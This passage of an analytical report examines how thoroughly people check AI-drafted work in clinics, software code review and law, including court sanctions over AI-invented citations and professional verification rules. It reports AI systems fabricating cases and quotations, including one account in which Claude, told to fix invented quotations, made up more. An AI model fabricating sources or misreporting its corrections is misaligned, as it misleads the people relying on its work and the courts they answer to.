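| | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts that clinicians edit | 80 | 12 |
| Edits that correct an error | 7 | 12 |
| Errors that reach patients | 13 | 8 |

Edit rates alone don't show how carefully doctors check AI drafts. Suppose Clinic A's doctors shorten the drafts and adjust the tone, noticing a third of the errors along the way, while Clinic B's doctors concentrate on the facts and leave good drafts alone. Clinic A would have the higher edit rate, even though Clinic B checks more carefully. Both patterns occur in practice. In one pilot that Hu and colleagues describe, physicians kept the draft's pleasantries but changed its substance, whereas some physicians in Biro's study edited a flawed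 draft and left the error in.

Measuring the escape rate requires examining messages after clinicians have sent them. Lijo recommends a blind audit of finished work done with and without AI, so that the auditor can't be harsher on one group. The comparison matters because doctors also make mistakes when they write their own replies.

### Reviews of AI-written code

Software companies keep much better records of checking than clinics or law firms do. A programmer submits each change as a pull request, and a colleague normally reviews it before it is merged into the shared code. The system records every review, comment and approval.

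*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief announced that AI should double productivity within a year, as measured by merged pull requests per engineer. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the average active developer submitted 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and about 90 percent of pull requests carried the company's label for AI-written code.

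The company's total volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of people who reviewed code grew only to 1.5 times. The approximate share of pull requests that received each kind of review changed as follows:

| Kind of review | At first | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Human approval without comment | 50% | 50% |
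| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

People reviewed more pull requests even though the percentage they reviewed fell. If the first column holds for early 2025, people reviewed 89 of every 100 pull requests at that time and skipped 11. By April 2026, every 100 had grown to 310, of which people reviewed about 211 and skipped about 99. They were reviewing more than twice as many pull requests as before and skipping about nine times as many.

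The typical reviewer came to approve roughly twice as many pull requests without comment, while the number she commented on stayed at about three a month. She may have read every line of the ones she approved silently and found nothing to say. But if she had read the additional changes as closely as before, she would presumably have commented on more pull requests, unless the code had improved a lot.

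Reviewers gave AI-labelled code at least as much attention as other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the announcement, AI-labelled pull requests were just as likely as others to get a human review, received about 9 percent more comments, and took about 20 percent longer from the first review to the merge. The reduced checking therefore seems to come from the volume of work and the company's decision to automate reviews.

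That company had unlimited budgets for AI tools, and others have automated less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), a study of code from 224 organizations, finds traces of AI in only 17 percent of pull requests by the end of its period. People reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests without such traces, both before and after AI agents arrived. The rate for AI-assisted pull requests was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappears when the results are weighted by contributor. It may therefore reflect who uses AI more than how colleagues treat the code.

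In open-source projects, where volunteers do much of the work, checks can be lighter still. *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests by people working with AI closed without an explicit review. Those from contributors with little responsibility for the code went through faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also finds that agents' pull requests merged faster than human ones on average, although pull requests from four of the five agents received more comments. One explanation it offers for the speed is that agents' changes are more limited in scope. That would fit the slower merges at the company, where the comparison adjusted for size.

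#### What reverts leave out

Two measures gave He and colleagues evidence against a sudden drop in quality, even if people checked less. The share of pull requests that the company merged went from 91 to 85 percent, which they call essentially flat. The share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. They warn that both measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

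The merge rate shows how many changes passed the check, so it can be high because the code is good or because the check is lenient. A revert is better evidence, but it happens only if an error gets past the check, someone notices it and traces it to a particular change, and the team undoes that change instead of repairing it with a new one.

The number of reverts can stay the same even when twice as many errors escape review. Suppose 100 of 1,000 changes contain an error. If careful reviewers catch 60, 40 escape. If people later notice half of those and revert half of the ones they notice, there will be ten reverts. If hurried reviewers catch only 20, 80 escape. With fewer people who know the code well, only a quarter of the 80 may be noticed. If half of those are reverted, there will again be ten reverts.

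The company's other records are inconclusive. Bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests, which could mean that AI-written code needed more repairs or that developers had time to fix old bugs. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, authors were no more likely to submit a bug fix in the same project than a new feature. The AI reviewers may have caught the errors that people no longer looked for, but only an audit of merged code or a test with planted errors could show whether they did.

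A law firm has even less evidence, because a lack of client complaints about wrong citations may mean only that no client checked them.

### The cost of reviewing every output

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) compared AI models with professionals on work such as reports, spreadsheets and slide decks from 44 occupations. On the 220 tasks used for the comparison, an expert needed an average of 404 minutes to do the work and 109 minutes to review a draft. An expert who reviews every draft therefore can't work more than 3.7 times faster (404/109) with AI, even if the drafts are instant and perfect. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes per draft, which lowers the limit to about 3.6. OpenAI's claim that models complete these tasks roughly 100 times faster than experts includes only the model's time, not the time spent on review.

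The 109 minutes are an imperfect measure of checking time because they come from graders who compared unlabeled pieces of work and explained their rankings. Reading a single draft may take less time, while checking every figure against its source may well take more.

The expert also loses time on drafts that fail. Graders preferred GPT-5's work to the human expert's in 39 percent of cases. Suppose she accepts those drafts and does the other tasks herself. Her average time per task is then

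4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404 = 360 minutes,

which makes her 1.12 times faster than without AI. If she instead keeps requesting and reviewing new drafts until one is good enough, she needs 113.5/0.39, or 291, minutes on average and is 1.39 times faster. This second figure is optimistic, because it treats every attempt as having the same chance of success. A model that has misunderstood a task will often misunderstand it again.

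Under either procedure, AI saves time only if more than 28 percent of its drafts are acceptable (113.5/404). GPT-5's rate was not far above this. With a newer model whose drafts were acceptable 80 percent of the time, the first procedure would take 194 minutes and make the expert about twice as fast. More than half of those minutes would be spent on review.

These calculations assume that she redoes a failed draft from scratch. A draft with one wrong figure may need only a small repair, so Lijo concludes that the speedup with GPT-5 is between 1.1 and 3.6. The calculations also assume that she recognizes every bad draft, which is doubtful given the experiments with planted errors. The calculations include the time a review takes but not how many errors it removes.

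### Does checking cancel the time saved?

Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI-drafted brief, which would take 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks it against the company filings, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six. A time log would show a saving of 84 minutes for the second analyst and only 56 for the first, even though the second left the errors for someone else to find. The software company's count of merged pull requests had a similar flaw, because it measured the increase in authors' output but not the doubling of each reviewer's load.

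Checking is most likely to take up the time an AI draft saves when the task is short, because reading the draft can take about as long as writing the answer. In one live pilot that Hu and colleagues reviewed, physicians with AI drafts spent longer reading, spent no less time replying, and sent longer replies. In another, clinicians reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion, but the time they spent didn't change, so the drafts wouldn't free up appointments for more patients.

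Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* suggests that AI drafts could make replies slower. Researchers analyzed 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians, and compared AI-written replies with the physicians' own. The AI's replies were often too long, left out follow-up questions, or included irrelevant or inaccurate medical details. In one case, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux was worried about constant nausea. The AI suggested she might need to adjust her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

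The researchers measured how much the texts differed and inferred that physicians may spend more time editing a draft than they would need to write a reply. They list measuring the actual editing time as future work. The difference between two texts is a rough guide to that time. Two good replies can share few words, so the physician could send the draft unedited even if her own reply would have been very different. The question about pregnancy is only one sentence long, but the physician has to think about the patient before she can add it.

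The other figures in the Dartmouth report are clinicians' estimates. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, says colleagues save about 25 percent of their time on shorter messages. He thinks a draft may take more time than it saves if the physician has to change 75 percent of it, and guesses that the benefit becomes substantial when less than 30 percent has to change.

Surveys that ask people how much time AI saves them can be badly wrong. The research organization METR timed 16 experienced programmers on 246 tasks, randomly allowing AI tools on some of them. The programmers took 19 percent longer with AI, and their estimates of the speedup were off by about 40 percentage points. When Lijo reanalyzed the data with a method suited to such a small group, the plausible range was from no slowdown to a 42 percent slowdown. The study used tools from early 2025 and doesn't show that checking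 caused the delay.

On other tasks, people still save time with AI. Lijo lists an experiment in which people finished writing tasks in 40 percent less time with AI and got better grades, and another in which consultants were 25 percent faster and did better work on tasks that suited the model. The research teams and the clinician who checked AI-extracted data against the source also saved time, and their results were at least as accurate as data extracted by hand.

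In data extraction, each answer has a definite place in the source, so a tool can display the relevant passage beside it. This may not be possible for a patient message or a consultant's report. A reviewer who finds a wrong answer also has to correct only that entry, while a GDPval expert who rejects a draft loses the time spent reviewing it and starts again. AI saves time overall when the check and the expected repairs together take less time than doing the work by hand.

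For the hypothetical brief, the time saved depends on what the lawyers check. Suppose the research and writing would take 20 hours by hand. Re-checking all 60 citations at six minutes each takes six hours, and corrections might take two more, so the firm saves 12 hours. But the re-check won't find the recent decision that the draft left out. If another lawyer spends ten hours on fresh research to look for omissions, the firm saves only two hours. The 20 hours for writing by hand already include that research and reading the cases.

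## Court cases and consultancy errors in which checking failed

When a false citation reaches a judge, the lawyers responsible usually have to explain who wrote the brief and who checked it, sometimes under oath. Their answers show more about how the check failed, including which steps let errors through, than a survey or software log can. These cases aren't typical of AI-assisted work, because errors that a colleague catches before filing don't lead to court orders.

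### Three AI reviews and no lookups

In June 2025 Steven Feldman, who practices alone in New York, asked a federal court to dismiss a trademark suit against his client. His brief cited 60 cases, and 14 of them didn't exist. Judge Katherine Polk Failla, in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC*, reconstructed how he had prepared it. He had given up his subscription to a legal database because of the cost, and said he didn't have time to go to a bar association library, where he could have used Westlaw or Lexis. Instead he found cases through Google and a cheaper research tool, vLex, and then had AI software review the brief three times. He ran some of the arguments through vLex, put the brief through the citation checker Paxton AI, and ran it through AI once more. He admitted that he hadn't fully checked the citations himself.

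With so many false citations, looking up even ten at random would very probably have exposed the problem, but the three AI reviews didn't. Feldman told another lawyer in the case that the tools he used, including vLex, don't verify Westlaw citations. A tool can't catch an error in an item it can't look up, however often someone runs it. It also gives no warning, and a lawyer in a hurry can easily mistake the lack of a warning for a clean result.

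The other lawyer, Joel MacMull, represented a co-defendant. Two days after the filing, he emailed Feldman a list of the faulty citations. He had found at least 13 invented cases and eight real ones that didn't contain the quotations in the brief. Feldman asked him to "run" a new draft, which MacMull and the judge took as a request to check the citations for him. MacMull refused and reported the errors to the court.

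Two of Feldman's later filings also contained false citations. One was to a nonexistent case, *Himmelstein v. Comcast*. Feldman testified that he had listed every case in a spreadsheet and downloaded them, but that he already had this one and had checked only the citation, not the substance. Failla didn't believe him. The correct citation was in an opposing brief, on the pages that Feldman's brief cited. In February 2026 she entered a default judgment, so his client lost without a ruling on its arguments. Her main reason was that he kept filing false citations after repeated warnings.

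### Four partners and an unread case

Feldman worked alone, but a large firm with several reviewers can fail in much the same way. In January 2025 an Illinois jury awarded $24 million to two children who had suffered brain damage from lead paint in an apartment owned by the Chicago Housing Authority. The authority's law firm, Goldberg Segalla, filed a motion against the verdict in March. In *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*, Judge Thomas Cushing (2025) describes how the firm prepared the motion.

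Danielle Malaty, a partner, researched and drafted parts of the motion with ChatGPT and didn't look up the cases it gave her. She sent her drafts to another partner, Daniel Woods, knowing that he, the appellate specialist William O'Connell and the lead trial lawyer Larry Mason would review her work. Mason signed the motion. He told the court that he had looked for typos and checked the facts of the trial, and that nobody expected him to check 58 cases.

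One of the cases was *Mack v. Anderson*, which ChatGPT had invented. It supported the authority's position in the main dispute about evidence, which was whether the jury could hear about other sources of lead in the neighborhood. Cushing doesn't describe what Woods and O'Connell checked, but Malaty and Mason both said they knew of no discussion of the case at the firm before the families' lawyer reported he couldn't find it.

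Each reviewer had a reason to rely on somebody else. Malaty said she expected her work to go through several layers of review, while Mason trusted O'Connell's expertise. The early-career nurses in the medication trial caught fewer errors when they knew that a colleague would check after them. The court record can't prove that the lawyers made less effort because they relied on others, but it shows that a list of four partners is weak evidence that anyone opened a case.

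The firm's AI policy may have made checking less effective. Until five days before the filing, the firm had banned AI unless its leadership and IT department approved, and Mason said the ban left him no reason to suspect an invented case. Reviewers who believe that a draft contains no AI text will look for the errors that people make, which rarely include invented precedents. The law firm Ropes & Gray describes a similar case in Louisiana, in which a lawyer left the draft and its review to a law clerk and a colleague, and didn't know that the brief had gone through ChatGPT or a similar program.

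Even a careful read-through might have exposed *Mack*, because the motion attributed the decision to the Supreme Court but cited the reports of the state's appellate court. A targeted check would have been safer. Mason argued that he couldn't be expected to read every case his partners cited. Cushing answered that Mason should at least have read a newly discovered, favorable case on the trial's central dispute. Mason had repeatedly lost that dispute, so a precedent that settled it in his favor should have been the first one he looked up.

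#### From one false citation to fifteen

The families' lawyer reported in May 2025 that *Mack* didn't seem to exist. In June the firm apologized for one improper citation and mentioned an "exhaustive investigation". At a hearing in July, Mason said three times that the problem was limited to one case. By then the firm had had 58 days to read the 58 cases.

The families' lawyer checked the other citations in the same motion and found 14 instances where a case didn't support the claim it was cited for. For example, the motion cited *Johnson v. Mers* as upholding a cut in damages for pain and suffering, but that case never went to trial. He also found at least a dozen errors in two earlier filings, including a second invented case.

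One false citation among 58 would be an error rate of 1.7 percent, but including the 14 misdescriptions raises it to about a quarter, assuming each involved a different case. Like the associate in the hypothetical example, the firm stopped after one invented case, even though it knew which of its lawyers had used ChatGPT. Malaty had also submitted about twelve invalid citations in another case, and a different judge fined her ten dollars for them the day before the July hearing. She didn't mention this at the hearing.

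ChatGPT may not have caused all the errors. The firm attributed only the two invented cases to AI and did not explain the false quotations or misdescribed holdings. A lawyer could have made some of those errors, although Cushing found them too blatant to be differences in interpretation.

The families' lawyer spent 59.5 hours uncovering the errors and seeking sanctions. Cushing ordered the firm to pay $49,500 and Mason to pay $10,000. He also struck out two sections of the motion, so the housing authority lost its argument that the damages were excessive. Looking up all 58 cases at six minutes each would have taken the firm less than six hours, though reading them closely enough to find every misdescription would have taken longer.

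#### Signing for someone else's work

Lawyers sometimes sign briefs written by a colleague from another office, often because the court requires a locally licensed lawyer. In June 2026 a federal judge in Mississippi fined four lawyers a total of $8,000 over briefs that cited nonexistent cases, and barred two of them from her district for two years. *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes her warning to local counsel against serving as a "rubberstamp". The Mississippi Free Press reports that two of the lawyers had used AI for research or drafting, and that the other two admitted signing without checking the sources.

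Keckley (2026) reports a Delaware case in which the local lawyer said he had received the brief at the last minute. The judge found that he and two other lawyers had broken professional rules, but sanctioned only the other two. A second signature adds no protection if the person who signs has no time to look up any of the cited cases.

### Corrections that nobody checked

Feldman claimed at one point that an automated citation check had put the false citations into his brief, and that he had mistaken them for corrections. Failla found this explanation incoherent, but an AI system did add errors to a brief in Louisiana in this way.

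W. Paul Wilkins, a lawyer for a man who had tripped over a security cable at a Lowe's store, had Claude draft a motion to keep certain evidence from the jury. A law clerk reviewed the draft and found that Claude had invented quotations. According to the judge's account, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026), Wilkins told Claude about the errors and left it to correct them, Claude made up more, and Wilkins filed the second version without review.

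Here a person checked the AI's work and caught errors, but the court still received a brief with false quotations. The formula q(1 − c·d) holds only if the checker removes every error they notice. If a repair succeeds only with probability r, the share of errors removed falls from c·d to c·d·r. Suppose a clerk checks every citation and notices 90 percent of the errors, but the AI system correctly repairs only half of those. Then 55 percent of the errors remain instead of 10 percent, plus any new ones the system added.

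The clerk's review also did not cover text that Claude wrote afterwards. Someone has to check the corrected passages again and find out whether the system changed anything else. Software that compares two versions can show every change. Wilkins promised a broader remedy, in which a person with a law degree would do a final check of every citation and quotation.

In *Brooks v. Lowes Home Centers LLC*, the judge found the errors himself (Edwards, 2026). He looked up the two cases cited for a claim that courts consistently treat earlier verdicts as irrelevant in a later, unrelated accident case. Neither dealt with earlier verdicts or settlements, and the cited page of one was about sanctions. This made him doubt the other citations, and he found false quotations attributed to five more cases. Searching for the case names would not have exposed the errors, because all of these cases were real.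 Some of the quotations were invented sentences, while one differed from the original only in using "policy" instead of "purpose".

In May 2026 Edwards fined Wilkins $1,000 and, according to the Straits Times, sent him on a three-hour course on AI in legal practice.

#### The wrong version

A corrected draft may also fail to reach the court. Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says 'human review', send it back*, describes a lawyer who told Florida's Fourth District Court of Appeal that he had found the fabricated authorities in an AI draft, removed them and prepared a corrected version. The court nevertheless received the uncorrected draft. It addressed his explanation in August 2026 in *JMOR Properties, LLC v. Artist Alley Townhomes, LLC* (2026).

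If the lawyer's account is true, his coverage and detection rate could both have been 100 percent without preventing any errors, because the failure came after the check. Hopkins, who has worked in policing and investigations, recommends that an organization tie each approval to a specific version so that people can see any later change. A lawyer could also search the document she has just filed for one of the citations she removed.

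A Minnesota lawyer told the court that he had researched published cases himself and given them to an AI program, expecting it to produce a brief. According to *Nuvola v. Wright* (2025), the brief contained nonexistent cases that nobody discovered until the court did its own research. Good sources may make errors less likely, but an AI system can still add a case that wasn't among them or misdescribe one that was. The lawyer could have checked the citations very quickly because he had researched the cases himself, so any he didn't recognize were suspicious.

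### Errors in consultants' reports

Consulting firms don't usually have to explain their checks to a judge, so less is known about why their errors weren't caught. Ghani (2026), an accountant writing for the professional body ACCA, lists four incidents involving the largest accounting firms. In October 2025 Deloitte Australia partly refunded the government's employment department for a report with invented citations. A similar incident at Deloitte Canada followed a month later. In both cases Deloitte acknowledged the errors and submitted amended reports.

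EY Canada recalled a report on loyalty points in May 2026. According to Ghani, one investigation found that up to 60 percent of the report's references were hallucinated. In June, GPTZero identified inaccurate case studies in a KPMG report about AI. These accounts are second-hand, and GPTZero benefits from publicizing such errors because it sells software for detecting AI text.

Ghani thinks it almost impossible that the firms published the reports without any review, and supposes that they reviewed them too vaguely. That is plausible, but he doesn't identify who checked what. If 60 percent of EY Canada's references were false, as reported, a reviewer who looked up three at random would have had a 94 percent chance of finding at least one false reference (1 − 0.4³). A reviewer who noticed nothing therefore probably opened very few of the sources, or none.

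The same report contained an error that a reader could have found without checking any source. Its summary put the global market for loyalty points at more than $200 billion, of which 30 to 50 percent, or $60 billion to $100 billion, remained unused. Later pages gave more than $200 billion as the value of the unused points alone. Ghani points out that an analytical review, which checks whether the figures are consistent with each other, would have caught this. For the invented references, which such a review wouldn't have caught, he recommends checking the sources manually.

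Comparing a document with a second source can reveal errors even when the document is internally consistent. Hopkins describes a case, *Arbuckle v Tanner*, in which AI-generated court transcripts carried the name, registration number and signature of a real transcriber. The opposing lawyers obtained an independent transcript and found 39 discrepancies. They also contacted the transcriber instead of relying on the signature, and learned that the transcriber had neither written nor certified the transcripts.

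### What a count of court cases leaves out

The French lawyer Damien Charlotin has collected court cases involving AI hallucinations in a public database since April 2023. In June 2026, the Straits Times article put the total at 1,600 cases from 35 countries, including 1,116 from the United States, 173 from Canada and 74 from Australia. In October, Demir cited a public tracker that listed 2,203 cases, although the two trackers may count cases differently.

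Many of these cases don't involve professionals, because people who represent themselves also use chatbots. In *Capital Standard v. U.S. Bank National Assoc* (2026), a Florida court counted 497 American cases involving attorneys in the database as of August 7, less than half of the American total from two months earlier.

In Charlotin's data, the number of recorded cases of hallucinations in court filings grew eightfold within a year. This could have happened without lawyers checking less carefully or AI systems making more errors per filing. If twice as many filings used AI, opponents noticed twice as large a share of the errors, and judges wrote about twice as large a share of the errors they heard of, the number of recorded cases would grow eightfold.

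Nobody knows how many AI-assisted briefs lawyers have filed, so the database can't provide a failure rate. It also can't show which checks work best, because it leaves out the briefs that caused no trouble. Suppose lawyers spot-checked 9,000 briefs and left 1,000 unchecked, and that 15 of the spot-checked briefs and five of the unchecked ones led to sanctions. The failure rate would be 1.7 per thousand with a spot-check and 5 per thousand without one, but the database would show three times as many failures after spot-checks.

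The size of a sanction is a poor measure of how bad the checking was. Malaty's twelve or so invalid citations in her other case cost her ten dollars, apart from the opponent's fees, while the errors in the housing case cost her firm and Mason $59,500. Cushing wrote that the most serious misconduct came after the lawyers had time to find and disclose the full extent of the errors. Failla likewise punished Feldman for persisting. A lawyer who misses as many errors but admits them at once may pay little or nothing.

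#### Lawyers' accounts of their own checks

Judges learn about the checking mostly from lawyers who are trying to avoid a sanction. In *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*, a New York lawyer swore that she manually cross-checks names, docket numbers and citations in legal databases and makes sure the cases support her claims. The judge said it was obviously false that she had done this for the two briefs before him, because a manual check would have instantly exposed each invented citation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* reproduces his reasoning.

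He was probably right, since a lawyer who looks up a case and finds nothing is likely to notice. The same reasoning would be much weaker for a misdescribed case, which a lawyer can open and still misjudge. The lawyer in the JMOR case may also have told the truth, but the public account relies on his own explanation.

#### Errors that nobody looks for

An error enters the public record only if somebody notices it and a court writes about it. If Feldman had withdrawn his brief when MacMull first emailed him, there might have been no sanctions order. Opponents also look harder at a firm once it has attracted attention, and firms whose first error went unnoticed haven't had that scrutiny. After Edwards questioned the citations in the Louisiana case, Lowe's reviewed the law firm's filings in other courts and alleged an "unchecked habit" of misquoting, according to Mealey's *Lowes Wants AI Sanction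 Order Expanded To Entire Firm, Citing 'Systemic Issues'* (2026).

Invented cases are the easiest errors to report, because an opponent only has to show that no such case exists. The judge in *Jimenez-Fogarty* counted only invented cases and left out real ones whose holdings the lawyer had completely mischaracterized, although he called such citations grossly misleading. Misdescriptions take longer to prove. In the Chicago case, a lawyer defending a $24 million verdict spent almost 60 hours on the errors and the motion about them, but few opponents would do this over a minor claim. Omissions are probably reported least. If a brief leaves out an unfavorable decision, the other side will cite it in reply, and nobody may learn that an AI system had overlooked it.

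Courts have started to make lawyers who file false citations pay for the work of exposing them. The National Law Review (2026) reports that in October 2026 Failla ordered Feldman to pay $38,877.59 for the investigation that exposed his citations and the effort to recover its cost. She reasoned that courts depend on lawyers to report false citations by the other side. If more judges do the same, opponents will check more citations and the number of known cases will rise, even if briefs become more accurate.

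Clinical notes and internal memos have no opposing lawyer who gains from finding a mistake. That there are few public cases about them therefore doesn't show that doctors and analysts check AI drafts more carefully than lawyers do.

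## What courts, regulators and professional bodies require

Courts expect a lawyer who cites 60 cases in a brief to read all 60, but an auditor can approve a company's accounts after testing 60 of its 10,000 invoices. The professions differ in how much error they tolerate. Courts don't accept even a few invented cases, whereas an auditor looks for errors large enough to mislead investors and accepts that small ones will remain.

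### Cases cited in court

In *Park v. Kim* (2024), a lawyer's reply brief cited only two decisions, and ChatGPT had invented one of them. She admitted that she hadn't read it. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, Connecticut and Vermont, based its response on Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Under this rule, a lawyer who files a document certifies that its legal arguments have a basis in law, as far as she knows after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances".

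The judges held that this wording requires lawyers, at the very least, to "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of" the authorities they rely on, so a spot-check isn't enough. They could think of no other way to make sure that the arguments were sound. They added that a licensed lawyer doesn't need a special AI rule to know that her filings must be accurate.

Judges in New York still apply this standard. According to The National Law Review, Judge Failla held that Feldman would have broken Rule 11 even if his account of the three AI reviews were true, because he had cited cases without reading them. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026) describes an October 2026 decision in which another federal judge found the same breach but imposed no sanction, because Rule 11 leaves sanctions to the judge's discretion.

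*Park v. Kim* therefore requires lawyers to read every authority they cite, and searching for the case name isn't enough. But no court can order lawyers to catch a given share of errors. A lawyer who reads a case and wrongly concludes that it supports her client has still met the reading requirement, and the error reaches the judge.

In England, the High Court's *Ayinde, R (on the application of) v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025) covers more of a lawyer's work. Lawyers who use AI for legal research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the official law reports, before using them to advise a client or argue in court. The judges wrote "check" rather than "read", so a lawyer might be able to confirm a simple point without reading the whole judgment. The duty also applies to a lawyer who relies on someone else's AI research, so the partner in the hypothetical example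 couldn't meet it by trusting the associate's 15 lookups.

The barrister in *Ayinde* cited a housing case that didn't exist, with the reference number of a case about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that a council must house an applicant while it reviews a decision, although the statute only permits this. Someone who checked only the cases would have missed the second error. The judges told managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers to take practical measures against such mistakes, and warned that courts would ask in future cases whether they had done so.

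England may add few specific rules. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure, published an interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, in 2026. According to Legal Futures' *CJC calls for declaration about AI use in drafting witness statements*, lawyers would have to declare that they had not used AI to prepare witness statements for trial. They wouldn't have to disclose AI use in written arguments, provided a named lawyer took responsibility for them. The council's project page, *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, listed no final report as of mid-November 2026.

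### New certification rules in American courts

Several American courts are spelling out what a signature on a filing means. The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, will apply the strictest of these rules from January 2027. Baker Botts' *Every Cite, Every Time* (2026) describes that rule and a pending proposal in Texas. The Florida Supreme Court's *Amendments to Florida Rule of General Practice and Judicial Administration 2.515* took effect in June 2026, as did the New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026), which offers a model rule that individual courts can adopt.

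| Court | Status in December 2026 | What the signer vouches for | Filings covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenth Circuit | Starts January 1, 2027 | Authorities exist, quotations and citations are accurate, and each authority supports its claim | All |
| Florida | Took effect June 15, 2026 | Authorities exist and are accurately cited | All |
| New York | Optional model rule | A careful review found no fabricated cases, statutes or other material | Those prepared with AI |
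| Texas | Awaiting a final order | Citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated | All |

Only the Tenth Circuit's rule explicitly requires someone to verify that each authority supports the claim it is cited for. This matters because misdescribed authorities are common among the court matters in Demir's tracker. Florida's phrase "accurately cited" could cover misdescriptions, or it could mean only that the name and reference are right. Lawyers in all these courts still have older duties not to mislead a judge, so a narrow certificate doesn't make a misdescription acceptable. But a lawyer in a hurry may treat the certificate as a complete list of what to check.

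In the final version of the Tenth Circuit's rule, the certification has the same force whether or not AI was used, according to a sentence quoted by Baker Botts. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, describes the rule as applying to filings that use AI, which was true of the September proposal. The broader wording avoids the problem in the Chicago case, where a partner trusted his firm's ban on AI. A Tenth Circuit panel that finds a breach can treat the affected argument as abandoned, strike the document or dismiss the appeal, so a client may lose because his lawyer skipped a check.

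Rules also differ on who may do the checking. Yeary (2026) reports that the federal court for western North Carolina requires a certificate that an attorney or paralegal has checked every statement and citation. The certificate also rules out AI for research, except for AI built into traditional legal research tools. Magesh and colleagues found that those tools hallucinate too, so the exception makes the paralegal's check important.

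Connecticut's judges require lawyers to verify all citations, authorities and evidence that generative AI produces, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*. Altoona Mirror's *State may require court filers to verify AI citations* (2026) reports that a Pennsylvania advisory committee was still considering a verification rule in November. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected a special rule in 2024 and reminded lawyers of their existing duties, but its notice cited the wrong rule, one about forms for bankruptcy appeals. The National Law Review's *The Tenth Circuit Should Adopt Its AI Verification Rule, With Clearer Standards* (2026), which identified the mistake, says that nothing suggests AI caused it and that anyone who read the cited rule would have noticed.

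These certificates mostly cover what is in the brief, so a lawyer could sign one truthfully and still leave out a recent decision against her client. English solicitors must tell the court about relevant cases, but only those they know about. A lawyer who left the research to an AI system may not know about a case it missed, and so may not have had to disclose it, but she may still have broken her separate duty to work competently.

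### Legal work outside court

Lawyers have more room to check only a sample of AI output when they aren't writing for a judge. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, explains how the association's model rules of conduct apply to generative AI. The opinion is advisory because each state sets its own binding rules. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer should check depends on the tool and the task.

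In the opinion's example, a lawyer uses an AI tool to summarize many long contracts. She doesn't necessarily have to read them all if she has already compared the tool's summaries of a smaller set with the contracts themselves and found the summaries accurate. A tool designed for legal work may need less checking than a general chatbot, especially if it has worked well for her before.

This doesn't conflict with *Park v. Kim*, because the opinion treats court filings separately. Before a lawyer submits AI output to a court, she has to review its analysis and citations and correct any errors. These errors include omitting controlling legal authority, so the opinion covers some omissions that the new certificates don't. A lawyer can therefore use a sample to decide whether to trust a tool's contract summaries, but she still has to read each case it suggests for a brief.

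The opinion doesn't specify how large the test set has to be. Suppose a company is buying a chain of shops with 400 leases, each summarized by AI. Its lawyer checks 60 randomly chosen summaries against the leases and finds no errors. She can be 95 percent confident that no more than about 18 of the other 340 summaries are wrong. That may be fine if an error means a slightly wrong estimate of the annual rent. But if a missed clause lets a landlord cancel the flagship store's lease, she should read that lease herself whatever the sample shows.

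### Samples in financial audits

Auditors follow written rules when deciding how much to test. ISA 530 is the international standard on audit sampling, and AS 2315 is the American one for audits of public companies. Both tie sample size to tolerable misstatement, the largest error the auditor can accept in the item she is testing, such as the money customers owe. The sample must be larger if she can tolerate less error, expects more error or needs greater confidence.

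Neither standard prescribes a formula, but one common method works like the rule of three, with money in place of items. Suppose customers owe a company $10 million on paper, the auditor can tolerate an error of $500,000, and she expects to find none. For 95 percent confidence she needs about

3 × 10,000,000/500,000 = 60

selections. If she can tolerate only $250,000, she needs 120. She gives every dollar the same chance of selection, so a $50,000 invoice is fifty times as likely to end up in the sample as a $1,000 one. As the tolerable error approaches zero, the required sample grows until it includes everything, which is effectively where *Park v. Kim* puts a lawyer with a list of citations.

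Both standards also require the auditor to project the errors in her sample onto the rest of the accounts. With 60 selections, each one represents about $167,000. If she finds that a $1,000 invoice should have been $900, it was overstated by 10 percent, so she must project an error of about $16,700 as well as correct the $100. The upper limit on the total error then rises from $500,000 to about $529,000, which is more than she can tolerate, so she needs more evidence. The associate who found one invented case among 15 citations, removed it and stopped would not have met this requirement.

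AS 2315 also requires an auditor to examine an item individually if she can't justify any risk of missing an error in it, for instance because the item alone exceeds the tolerable amount. This targeted checking, with a sample of the remaining items, would be a sensible model for the lawyer with 400 leases.

#### AI text in the auditor's own files

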